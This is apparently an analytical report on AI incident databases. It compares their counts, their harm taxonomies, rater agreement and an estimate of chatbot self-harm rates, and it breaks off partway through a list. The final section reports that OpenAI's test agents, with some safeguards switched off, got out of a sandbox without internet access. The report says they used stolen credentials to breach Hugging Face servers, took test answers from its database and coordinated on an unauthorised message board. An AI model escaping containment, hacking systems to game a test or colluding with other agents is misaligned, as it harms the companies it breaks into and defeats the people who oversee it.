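The monitor's great advantage is its reach. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the AI Incident Database, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. The monitor processes about a thousand news events a day in many languages. It can list a case within days, while the database took almost four years to add the Kansas police case. Stanford HAI says the database's human editors produce better records but add cases more slowly. The monitor's wider reach hasn't fixed the shortage of African cases, however.

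Software could also be better than human editors for measuring trends, because its count doesn't depend on how quickly editors work. But the OECD would have to keep the same models and instructions for several years, which it hasn't yet done.

The monitor publishes a reason for every label, so outsiders can see that the Taiwan case is in the wrong category. Correcting the total is harder because the duplicates are scattered through thousands of entries and the website limits downloads to 100 results at a time.

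Stanford HAI points out that the OECD's database and the AI Incident Database both show a sharp increase, and Help Net Security describes the OECD's monthly figures as "a similar pattern" to the AI Incident Database's yearly ones. Mengesha and colleagues think the two probably draw on largely the same sources, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks. If journalists took more interest in AI failures, both counts would rise even if the failures themselves didn't.

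Mengesha and colleagues still defend using databases that overcount. They argue that so much AI harm goes unreported that even an inflated count is probably a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. This argument is convincing for fraud, since the single entry about Brazil represents a huge number of victims. It is less convincing for rare harms that get heavy coverage, such as deaths involving self-driving cars. If reporters cover nearly every death and write about it again when someone sues or a court rules, the monitor could easily list more deaths than there were.

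## How harm categories change the picture drawn from the same incidents

The number of AI failures in a list of incidents depends on how failure is defined. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives labels for 988 incidents, assigned by software using categories from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Three of the labels could each reasonably be taken to mean "AI failure", and the share of incidents they cover ranges from 26% to 71%, depending on the label.

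| What "AI failure" might mean | Incidents | Share of 988 |
|---|---|---|
| AI was the main cause | 699 | 71% |
| The outcome was unintentional | 560 | 57% |
| The main risk was "AI system safety, failures, and limitations" | 261 | 26% |

The 71% includes systems that did what their owners wanted. Since 416 incidents were intentional and only 289 had a main cause other than AI, at least 127 must have been both intentional and caused by AI. The 26% leaves out many malfunctions, because each incident gets only one risk domain. A biased hiring tool would probably count as discrimination (219 incidents), and a chatbot that falsely accuses someone of a crime would probably count as misinformation (109).

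### Four ways to sort an incident

CSET's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* sorts incidents by whether the harm to the victim is tangible or intangible. An outsider can observe and verify tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss. Intangible harm, such as discrimination or a loss of privacy, is harder to observe directly. The framework also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may still occur.

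CSET's test for AI harm is stricter than the AI Incident Database's "implicated" standard. It requires that someone or something experienced a harm, or a risk of one, directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. The database's *CSETv1 Charts* show that applying this test changes the ranking of sectors. Among all the incidents that CSET's annotators classified, arts and entertainment came second with 35 cases, ahead of transport with 28. Among the incidents that passed the test, transport came second with 21 cases, and arts and entertainment had 19.

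The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme (GMF) is for engineers who want to know why a system went wrong. It records the system's goal, the methods its developers used and the technical fault that led to the harm. News reports seldom include the methods or the fault, so Pittaras and McGregor set out a way to infer them in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*. The annotator takes the goal from the news report and looks up earlier incidents with the same goal. The annotator then uses those incidents and general engineering knowledge to infer the likely methods, and uses the methods to infer the likely faults. Each label is marked "known" if it is almost certain and "potential" if it is only probable. In the first batch, which covered about 12% of the AI Incident Database, roughly half the labels were "known" and half "potential". The most common known fault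 is now "generalization failure", with 68 incidents, according to the database's *GMF* page.

MIT has two schemes. Its causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI was the main cause, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. Its domain taxonomy has seven domains:

1. Discrimination and toxicity
2. Privacy and security
3. Misinformation
4. Malicious actors and misuse
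5. Human-computer interaction
6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

These contain 24 subdomains, such as "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" (4.3) and "lack of capability or robustness" (7.3).

Sidhu and colleagues treat the domain taxonomy as a classification of harms. Mylius (2025), who built the software that assigns the labels, describes it in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* as a classification of risks and points out that it has no category for death or financial loss. Mylius's description is better because the taxonomy mixes kinds of harm, such as "discrimination", with causes, such as "malicious actors", and an incident that involves both has to be assigned to one or the other.

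### Three incidents under all four schemes

In early 2024, an employee at the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee then sent the fraudsters $25.6 million in 15 transfers, as Fortune (2024) reported. The AI Incident Database lists this as *Incident 634*.

One night in March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing the road with her bicycle. The software was not programmed to recognise and react to jaywalkers, according to documents described in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (Beene and Levin, 2019). The AI Incident Database lists the crash as *Incident 4*.

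In the third case, Facebook's mistranslation of a "good morning" post led Israeli police to arrest a Palestinian man in 2017. No Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest, according to a Haaretz report quoted in Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous*.

In the table, an asterisk marks a label inferred here from the scheme's definitions. The others are published labels.

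| Scheme | Arup fraud | Uber crash | Facebook mistranslation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Tangible (money), occurred* | Tangible (death), occurred* | Intangible (civil rights), occurred* |
| GMF goal | Video generation* | Autonomous driving* | Translation |
| GMF fault | None obvious* | Generalization failure* | Distributional bias, limited training data |
| MIT causal | Human, intentional, post-deployment | AI, unintentional, post-deployment | AI, unintentional, post-deployment* |
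| MIT domain | 4.3, fraud | 7.3, lack of capability | 1.3, 3.1, 5.1 or 7.3* |

The Arup fraud is hard to classify under GMF because the deepfake software worked as intended when it produced a convincing face. An annotator could blame whoever made the tool easy for criminals to get, but that is a fault in how people released the software. The fraud is easy to classify by harm, though automated classification can still get it wrong. The summary in the OECD's *AI Deepfake CFO Scam Nets HK$200 Million* (2024) correctly describes a theft, but the machine-written explanation beneath it discusses "non-consensual deepfake images", which sounds more like a violation of privacy.

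Two of the Uber crash's causal labels are debatable, even though the crash looks like a plain malfunction. Police said the car's safety driver was streaming a television show until about the time of the crash, and a classifier that gave more weight to the driver's job could have made "human" the main cause. The "post-deployment" label is also doubtful. In MIT's taxonomy, deployment means use by end users and not just by developers, and this was Uber's own test car. CSET's scheme handles the case better because it has a separate field for developers' tests in real-world conditions.

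The mistranslation could go in any of four MIT subdomains. The software performed poorly (7.3) and produced false information (3.1). Arabic's many dialects make it hard to translate by machine, so the service may have worked worse for Arabic speakers than for others (1.3). The police also trusted a translation that a colleague could have checked in seconds (5.1, overreliance). An analyst who chose 5.1 would recommend training police officers, while one who chose 7.3 would recommend better software. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* warns that fixes aimed only at the model can miss failures of human oversight, such as the police's failure to check this translation.

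### Misuse or malfunction?

The balance between misuse and malfunction depends on which AI systems an analyst includes. Li and colleagues examined 499 generative AI incidents by hand and found use-related problems in 301 of them. Malicious use, such as fraud and fake pornography, accounted for 198. Problems from development and testing, such as a chatbot stating falsehoods as facts, appeared in 118. An earlier study by Velázquez and others covered 639 incidents involving many kinds of AI and found that most harms weren't malicious.

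Li and colleagues think the difference arises because generative AI does harm in different ways from older systems. That is plausible, since a voice generator is much more useful to criminals than a face-recognition camera. But some of the gap could come from the methods, because Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify incidents, while Li and colleagues did it by hand.

Li and colleagues also allow an incident to have more than one cause. When a lawyer submits invented court cases from a chatbot, they record both a false output and improper use, because the harm needed both. A scheme with one label per incident would count the same case as either an AI failure or a human failure. Much of the split between "human" and "AI" causes can therefore reflect the scheme's rule for choosing a label when both apply.

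### What MIT's tracker finds

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT AI Incident Tracker applies these and several other categories to 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of incidents due to lack of capability or robustness fell from 2021 to 2025. The shares caused intentionally and by people rather than AI both rose every year. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation also made up a growing share. Across all years, about half of incidents were intentional, and only 2% happened before deployment.

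These four findings probably mostly reflect one trend, the rise in deepfake scams. Each scam counts as intentional, human-caused and fraudulent, so it raises those three shares and lowers the share due to poor capability. Deepfakes made up about half of the 2025 count, enough to move all four shares.

A category's share of incidents can also fall while the number of incidents in it rises. Stanford HAI published totals of 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Suppose, hypothetically, that lack of capability caused 30% of the incidents in 2024 and 20% in 2025. The number of such incidents would have risen from about 70 to 72 while their share fell by a third, so the falling share would not be evidence that AI had become more reliable.

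The tracker also sorts incidents by the four risk levels in the EU AI Act. The Act bans "unacceptable" uses, regulates "high-risk" ones, requires some transparency for "limited" risk and leaves "minimal" risk alone. The MIT AI Risk Initiative currently puts 5% of incidents in the unacceptable level and 26% in the high-risk level, which leaves 69% for the two lower levels. An earlier version, the initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*, put the top two levels at 3% and 35%.

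MIT's software has almost certainly moved many old incidents from high-risk to other levels, so the lower high-risk share probably doesn't mean that newer incidents are less often high-risk. The earlier version attributed 426 incidents, or 35%, to malicious actors, so it must have covered about 1,200 incidents, of which about 425 were high-risk. If the current 26% refers to all 1,600 incidents, about 415 are high-risk now. The number of high-risk incidents therefore didn't grow, even though the tracker gained about 400 incidents. MIT announced in June 2026 that it would reclassify the whole dataset with a different model and revised instructions, which may explain the change.

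Other results have changed between versions too. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Timeline* reported a clear rise since 2022 in the share of incidents involving false or misleading information, but the current list of findings doesn't include it. An earlier copy of the MIT page on the AI Incident Database's site had 270 incidents in the system failures domain. The later copy had 261, even though the number in most other domains had grown.

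The EU AI Act's risk levels are also a poor guide to how much damage an incident did, because they depend on what a system is for. The Act's main requirement for deepfakes is disclosure, so the deepfake software used in the Arup fraud would probably be classed as "limited" risk, even though Arup lost $25.6 million.

### How bad was it?

The tracker has a separate severity scale with 13 types of harm and five levels, from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". The original ten types come from CSET's work and include physical harm, financial loss, damage to property, privacy infringement and harm to democratic norms. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* lists three that the tracker's makers added: psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge or beliefs) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

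One incident can cause several types of harm, so adding the totals for each type counts some incidents more than once. For example, an incident in which a chatbot encouraged a suicide could count under physical harm, psychological harm and toxic content.

"Negligible" is even easier to misread, because it includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. The Uber crash killed someone, but it would probably be rated "Negligible" for at least ten of the 13 types. A chart of all the ratings could therefore be mostly "Negligible" even if every incident in it were fatal. The tracker offers a better chart, which uses each incident's highest rating in any category. But that chart would show a "severe" loss of privacy and a "severe" injury as equal, though Mylius doesn't claim that a given level means the same thing for different harms.

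Near misses can get very different ratings on different scales. CSET's older scale, described by the AI Incident Database, counted an event as severe if a few people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed". Incidents in which Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights without hitting anyone might have qualified. MIT's scale rates the harm caused, so the same incidents would probably be rated negligible.

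The scale leaves out diffuse harms, such as job losses that build up over many events. Paeth and colleagues describe the same problem with recommendation algorithms, whose effects on a society may be impossible to see in any one person. The domain counts in an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Timeline* showed no more than three socioeconomic and environmental incidents in any year. This is weak evidence that such harms are rare, because a database of events is poorly suited to capturing them.

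### Do raters agree?

Expert raters often disagree about severity. For its June 2026 pilot study, MIT had two people with backgrounds in AI research independently classify the same ten incidents. They used written criteria and only the reports in the database.

MIT measured their agreement on severity and EU risk level with quadratic weighted kappa, a statistic that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In words, it is

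kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

where each disagreement counts as the square of the distance between the two ratings. If one rater chooses level 2 and the other chooses 3, that adds 1, while a 1 and a 4 add 9. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

The two experts' agreement scored 0.31 for severity, usually described as "fair", and 0.56 for the EU risk level, usually described as "moderate". On severity, they disagreed 69% as much as they would have by chance. The statistic can understate agreement when most ratings fall in one category, as they may have here, but these severity ratings are still a weak basis for a chart of severe incidents.

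MIT then compared labels from eight language models with those the experts settled on after discussion. Several models matched or beat the experts' level of agreement on severity, domain and cause. The EU levels were much harder, and four of the eight models did worse than chance on them. After MIT clarified the instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five taxonomies tested.

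That result is encouraging but easy to overstate. If the experts barely agree with each other, a model that agrees with them equally well can still be wrong often. The comparison also slightly favours the models, because MIT compared them with a consensus, which should contain fewer individual mistakes than the single expert's ratings used for the human baseline. MIT developed the clarified instructions on the same ten incidents it used to test them, and plans to hold back other incidents for future checks. With only ten incidents, one changed label moves an exact-match score by ten percentage points.

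From earlier spot checks, Mylius estimated that the software's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points on a scale of 0 to 10 in about 20% of incidents. This is only a rough guide to the size of current errors, because the tracker switched to a scale of 1 to 5 in June 2025 and reclassified every incident (AI Incident Tracker, 2025). A two-point error matters much more on the shorter scale, where it can move a harm from "Negligible" to the middle rating.

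The choice of model also matters. When MIT ran each model three times on the same incidents, average consistency was 94% for Opus 4.6 and 69% for Haiku 4.5, the least consistent model. Frequent changes of model could therefore create trends that don't reflect the incidents themselves, unless the tracker's makers reclassify the old incidents each time, as they did in 2025.

### One taxonomy or several?

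The main argument for using several taxonomies is that people need different information from the same records. A car engineer wants to know why the Uber software missed a pedestrian, an insurer wants to know what the Arup fraud cost, and a regulator may want to know whether the law already covers either case. The AI Incident Database's makers also assume that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

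Sidhu and colleagues note that none of the schemes on the database's site covers every incident. In 2024, when the database had more than 750 incidents, Paeth and colleagues counted 214 with CSET labels and 188 with GMF labels. This partial coverage makes results from different schemes hard to compare. Autonomous driving is the most common known goal in GMF, with 37 incidents against 18 for chatbots, while the most common purpose in MIT's tracker is making deepfake videos. The results probably differ mainly because GMF's annotators covered older incidents, not because of any disagreement about what AI does.

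In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) argue for a common standard. They found that the AI Incident Database had no field for the sector affected, while AIAAIC had none for the affected parties. Neither had fields for severity or cause. Researchers can't easily combine records like these. Mylius similarly told TIME that the lack of a comprehensive structure makes it very hard to see patterns across whole datasets.

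Agarwal and Nene's argument is strong for basic facts, because every database could record the date, place, system, victims and known losses in the same way without agreeing on a theory of harm. It is weaker for categories. Their own taxonomy is specific to infrastructure such as telecoms and energy because they think a general one would miss important details, which is close to an argument for having several taxonomies.

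Adopting a single taxonomy would also require settling disputes that the existing ones leave open. Agarwal and Nene say that smog from the gas turbines at an xAI data centre isn't an AI incident, since no AI application caused it. But MIT's domain taxonomy explicitly includes the energy use of data centres in its subdomain for environmental harm. Choosing between these views would change which harms appear in the statistics.

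Any taxonomy will also need revising as the technology changes. Sidhu and colleagues note that categories based on the AI methods of ten years ago would now put most incidents under "other", but that constant revision makes it impossible to compare one year with another. Database maintainers could reduce the problem by keeping the old labels whenever they introduce new ones. Then, when the high-risk share drops from 35% to 26%, anyone could check how much of the drop came from new incidents rather than from relabelling old ones.

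## Chatbots and self-harm: why a rising count can mean a falling rate

Chatbots probably gave more bad answers to people thinking about suicide or self-harm in 2025 than in 2024, even though each such conversation was less likely to go badly. In their main case study, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that poor responses to US users rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while the number of conversations in which one could occur tripled. The news databases also show an increase, but its size ranges from threefold to 55,000-fold depending on how one interprets the entries.

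### A question in four parts

Mengesha and colleagues want analysts to define what they are measuring before they count anything. Here they consider conversations in which US users turn to a conversational AI system for support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask in how many of these conversations per calendar year the system encourages those thoughts or acts, or fails to discourage them. The question follows their four-part template, SORT.

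| Part | What it specifies | In this study |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Conversations between US users and conversational AI systems |
| Opportunity | What exposes the subject to the harm | The user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Risk event | The harm to count | The system encourages these, or fails to discourage them |
| Timeframe | The period | A calendar year (2024, then 2025) |

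The subject is a conversation, so a person who has five conversations is counted five times. The denominator includes only conversations that present an opportunity for the risk event, which excludes chats about topics such as recipes and homework. The risk event is a bad answer, whether or not anyone gets hurt afterwards, so this study includes far more events than a count of AI incidents would.

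Analysts can change any part of the question and get a different, equally valid one. If they set the subject to "teenagers" and the risk event to "completed suicides", most cases in this study would become what Mengesha and colleagues call partial matches, such as an adult's death or a teenager's suicide attempt.

### What the databases contained

Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database with a language model that compares each entry with the question and estimates how many instances of harm the entry describes. It found two matches for 2024, both suicides, and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three were safety tests in which testers had got chatbots to give bad answers. The other three were composite narratives, like those in the OECD's monitor.

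The model's estimate of total harm rose from two instances to between 10,014 and 110,025. Two of the composite narratives wrongly account for nearly all of that increase.

The first is almost certainly the AI Incident Database's *Incident 975*, whose title begins "At Least 10,000 AI Chatbots" and mentions eating disorders, self-harm and sexualized minors together. The number comes from *Character Flaws*, a report by Graphika, a firm that maps online communities. Graphika found over 10,000 chatbots presented as sexualized minors. That figure doesn't include self-harm chatbots, which the report discusses separately. The estimate therefore seems to include 10,000 chatbots as if they were conversations, even though they also belong to a different kind of harm. By default, the language model was given only an entry's title, description and the names of the parties, so it couldn't have caught the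 mistake.

The second appears to be the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1253*, which covers OpenAI's disclosure that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users a week show signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence. That figure counts people in distress, including everyone the chatbot answered well. They belong in the denominator of the harm rate, but the estimate counts some of them as harmed.

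The OECD's monitor produced eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and composite narratives, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth* (2025) is a typical composite. It combines "multiple lawsuits and reports" about several chatbots, and the explanation beneath it is about conspiracy theories and eating disorders.

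| What adds one to the total | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: matching entry | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| AI Incident Database: estimated instance of harm | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | 5,000- to 55,000-fold |
| AI Incident Database: individual case | 2 | 6 | 3-fold |
| OECD monitor: matching entry | 8 | 77 | Nearly 10-fold |
| OECD monitor: individual case | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |

Lawsuits are likely to widen the gap between entries and cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight US states suing OpenAI on the same day in October 2026. The states had coordinated, shared lawyers and used large identical passages, but filed separately. A tracker that opened an entry for each filing would gain eight entries, even though nothing new had happened to a user.

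Mengesha and colleagues say the database figures at least point in the same direction as the main estimate. Even that claim is too strong under their own procedure, which requires the software to abstain if either year has fewer than three full matches. The AI Incident Database had only two for 2024.

### Rebuilding the estimate from use data

Nobody publishes the number of conversations that fit the question, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated it by combining partial sources. This is the second of their four tiers of evidence. The first is direct measurement, the third is expert judgement, and the fourth is abstention, for when even experts can't agree on the order of magnitude.

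They began with ChatGPT's 140 million weekly users in January 2024. About 18% of users are in the United States, which gives 25 million. ChatGPT had roughly three quarters of the web traffic to the main AI platforms, so they scaled this up to about 34 million US users of all chatbots. The same steps give 243 million for December 2025.

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each of these users has one such conversation a week, there were about 51,000 a week at the start of 2024 and 365,000 a week at the end of 2025. The yearly totals are roughly 4 million for 2024 and 12 million for 2025.

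The last input is the share of poor responses, which Mengesha and colleagues inferred from OpenAI's published test results. The share was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after OpenAI released GPT-5, and 8% from October, after it updated that model.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 ÷ 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Poor responses (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
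| Poor responses per relevant conversation (rate) | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

The published paper gives the last ratio as "3/1.7 = 0.55", which is upside down, since 3 divided by 1.7 is about 1.8. The change in the rate is the growth in harm divided by the growth in exposure:

(4 ÷ 2.4) ÷ (12 ÷ 4) = 1.67 ÷ 3 = 0.56

The rate fell by 44%. The paper's conclusion is right, and only the printed division is wrong.

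Total harm still grew because use grew faster than the chatbots improved. When conversations triple, the number of poor responses falls only if the rate drops below a third of its old level, which here means below 20%, and the average for 2025 was 33%. On the same figures, conversations that went well rose from 1.6 million to 8 million, so OpenAI could truthfully advertise a fivefold increase while a critic complained of 1.6 million additional poor responses.

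The yearly totals also don't show a sharp fall in late 2025. Under the study's assumptions, chatbots gave about 31,000 poor responses a week in January 2024 and roughly 145,000 in July 2025. By December 2025 they gave about 29,000, fewer than at the start, despite having seven times as many users. Comparing the second half of 2025 with the first would show total harm falling by more than 40%. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses a spike and reversal within a period, which is why the yearly totals show harm growing even though it fell steeply after July.

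### How much weight the assumptions can bear

The 60% is the weakest number in the calculation. It comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reports tests on conversations chosen because they were likely to produce bad answers. OpenAI warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) described such tests as closer to a worst case. They typically use very long conversations that already contain bad answers from older models. The addendum said that undesired responses in sensitive situations have "extremely low prevalence" in real use.

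So 60% and 33% are almost certainly far too high for ordinary conversations, and so are the counts based on them, 2.4 million and 4 million. The count could still have risen while the rate fell. If the true shares were a hundredth as large in both years, there would have been 24,000 poor responses in 2024 and 40,000 in 2025, and the rate would still have fallen by 44%.

That works only if the models improved as much in real conversations as in the tests. The study's shares imply an 87% drop between the older models and the October update, but OpenAI's other measures show smaller gains. OpenAI estimated that undesired answers in real use fell 65% as it rolled out the new model and other safeguards. Clinicians who compared answers to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesired ones from the new model than from GPT-4o, the model before GPT-5.

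With the clinicians' figure, the yearly rate would have fallen by only 20% to 30%, depending on whether the improvement came in August or October, and total harm would have more than doubled. The rate still falls, but the result is considerably less flattering for the company. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, and an answer can discourage self-harm yet still fall short of OpenAI's guidelines.

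The fall in the rate isn't independent evidence that chatbots became safer. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by OpenAI's shares, so dividing harm by exposure returns those shares, averaged over the year. They also held the share constant from January 2024 to July 2025, so the calculated rate could not rise or fall during that period.

The exposure estimate has different problems. The study applies the 0.15% to all 24 months, though it was a first estimate, published in October 2025. OpenAI says it may change materially, partly because rare conversations are hard to detect. If its software wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 2,000, a third of the 0.15% would be false alarms. The measure is also narrower than the study's question in one respect, because many people seek support over suicidal thoughts without showing explicit signs of a plan or intent.

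A broader definition can produce a much larger figure. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that published estimates "diverge sharply". One developer found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages, while a survey found that 72% of teenagers had used chatbots as companions. McBain and colleagues suggest that such figures may reflect different definitions rather than conflicting measurements of the same thing.

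The user numbers also look too high. The estimate of 243 million weekly chatbot users would include nearly all of the roughly 249 million US adults who use the internet, a figure Mengesha and colleagues cite in another of their case studies. Scaling by web traffic probably counts people once for every chatbot they use. This has little effect on the rate, because the same users appear in both harm and exposure, but it does affect the totals. A survey cited in the study found that the share of adults using chatbots for health information doubled in a year. If relevant conversations had also doubled instead of tripling, poor responses would have risen by only about a tenth.

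The study assumes that other chatbots have the same proportion of users in crisis as ChatGPT and improved at the same pace. ChatGPT's share of users fell from around 80% to 60% over the two years, so the 2025 estimate depends more on this assumption. If other chatbots had handled 35% of the conversations that year and hadn't improved at all, their rate of poor responses would have stayed at 60%. The combined rate would then be about 42% instead of 33%, and poor responses would have risen to 5.1 million. The rate would still have fallen overall, but this could hide a worsening rate for teenagers, who figure in most of the prominent suicide cases and are drawn to companion apps such as Character.AI, which are designed to agree with their users.

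Surveys don't rely on journalists or OpenAI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review article, cites a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That is about 510 teenagers, compared with 12 entries for the whole country in the AI Incident Database. People can misremember or misread a conversation, and a single survey can't show a trend, but this one suggests that the databases miss nearly all such cases.

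### If only deaths count

Most people who read that chatbots are causing more self-harm will think of deaths and injuries rather than bad answers. If the risk event is defined as something closer to those harms, the rate no longer falls.

The cleaned-up case count tripled in both databases, and so did the number of relevant conversations. The AI Incident Database has two cases for 4 million such conversations in 2024 and six for 12 million in 2025, a rate of 0.5 per million in both years. Since the six include self-harm and suicidal thoughts as well as suicides, the rate for deaths alone may have fallen. One more case in 2025 would have raised the overall rate.

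The change in the rate also depends on whether cases or harms are counted. The OECD monitor's three cases in 2025 include a murder-suicide, and Mengesha and colleagues count four harms that year, compared with one in 2024. The rate was flat when measured by cases but rose by a third when measured by harms.

The list of cases is also incomplete. A death enters the databases only if someone learns that the person had been confiding in a chatbot and makes it public. The parents of a 29-year-old American woman who died in February 2025 discovered her conversations with ChatGPT five months later. The mother of a man who died that November sued OpenAI the following January. As more families hear of such cases and check, the count of known deaths will rise even if such deaths don't become more common.

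*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes a partial remedy from epidemic tracking. Analysts estimate how long reports usually take to arrive and adjust recent counts upward to allow for reports still to come. This would help account for lawsuits filed late, but not for cases in which nobody ever opens the chat history.

Deaths per conversation is also an awkward measure. Several of the people who died had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over months, and the risk may depend more on the whole relationship than on any one exchange. A rate per user would be better for studying that risk, but an analyst would need to know how many vulnerable people talk to chatbots at length, which OpenAI's weekly percentages don't measure.

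The flat rate doesn't refute the main result, because chatbots may well have answered better on average while the worst outcomes stayed as frequent. This is particularly plausible if those outcomes come from long conversations in which safeguards work poorly.

### Four trajectories and one refusal

Mengesha and colleagues turn the two trends, exposure and harm per exposure, into one of four labels.

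| | Rate falling | Rate rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating: monitor closely | Escalating: urgent attention |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding: continue the strategy | Concentrating: targeted measures |

The self-harm case is classified as "mitigating". Readers may take this to mean that the problem is shrinking, even though the count is rising, or that safeguards are working. The two trends alone can't establish that safeguards are working, because the rate can also fall when new users are at lower risk than existing ones.

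If either trend is too flat or too uncertain, the verdict is "unclassifiable". For self-harm, the study gives "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. The authors adjusted these weights, so they are not plain probabilities.

They assigned each harm estimate an uncertainty factor of two and each exposure estimate a factor of 1.5. For the 2024 harm estimate, this means the true figure should lie between 1.2 million and 4.8 million with 95% probability. Software then drew random values from these ranges many times and classified each draw. With these inputs, about 82% of draws were mitigating, 14% were escalating and 4% were too flat to classify as either.

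The adjustment lowers the trajectories' probabilities when the direction of a trend is uncertain. For each trend, the software takes the difference between the chance of a rise and the chance of a fall. For the rate, this is 82% minus 14%, or 68%. For exposure, it is almost 100%, since use clearly grew. The software multiplies the two differences to get 68%, divides that among the four trajectories in their original proportions, and labels the remaining 32% "unclassifiable". Mitigating receives a little over 58%.

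The weight is therefore more conservative than a plain probability would be, but it allows for the wrong uncertainty. The software draws harm and exposure independently, although an error in the user numbers would affect both and largely cancel out. The factor of two is a rough judgement by the authors, and random draws cannot test whether OpenAI's difficult test conversations resemble real ones.

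The verdict is firmer for self-driving cars than for chatbots because US regulators require companies to report certain crashes, whereas the chatbot harm figures come from a company's tests. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 of these crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the cars' mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so crashes fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 per million miles. As with the chatbots, the count nearly doubled while the rate fell by over 40%. The verdict "mitigating" gets a weight of 91%.

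Deepfake investment scams are hard to classify this way because both the harm and the exposure are poorly measured. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 to 73,000, but only the 2025 report gives the number that mentioned AI, and most victims never complain. Exposure, which here means the number of attempts, is even harder to measure because criminals don't publish it. For deepfakes in general, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* substitutes the number of users of the code-sharing site GitHub who have starred the main open-source tools. That number measures interest among programmers, and a single fraudster with one of those tools can target thousands of people. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that attempts are growing faster than losses, which would make the scams "mitigating", but they leave the case unclassified.

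## The Hugging Face breach and the legal threshold for reporting

Self-driving cars are one of the few sources of AI harm with a usable official count, because crash reports are mandatory. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws that California, New York and Illinois have now passed requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to report incidents too, and the EU has its own rules. The resulting counts will probably be very small. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into another company's servers, and California officials said the event fell below the state's reporting threshold.

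### The breach

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never meant to release. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the test in an environment without direct internet access.

The agents got out anyway. According to OpenAI (2026), they worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke in with the help of stolen credentials, and took the solutions from its production database. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that the agents were its own.

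The size of the breach depends on what is counted. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into four accounts at other online services. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined the attack. All of this could also be counted as a single breach, and California's official count does not include it.

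### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, said at a hearing on August 10 the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told the news site Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither statement explains which part of the definition the breach failed to meet.

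The text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
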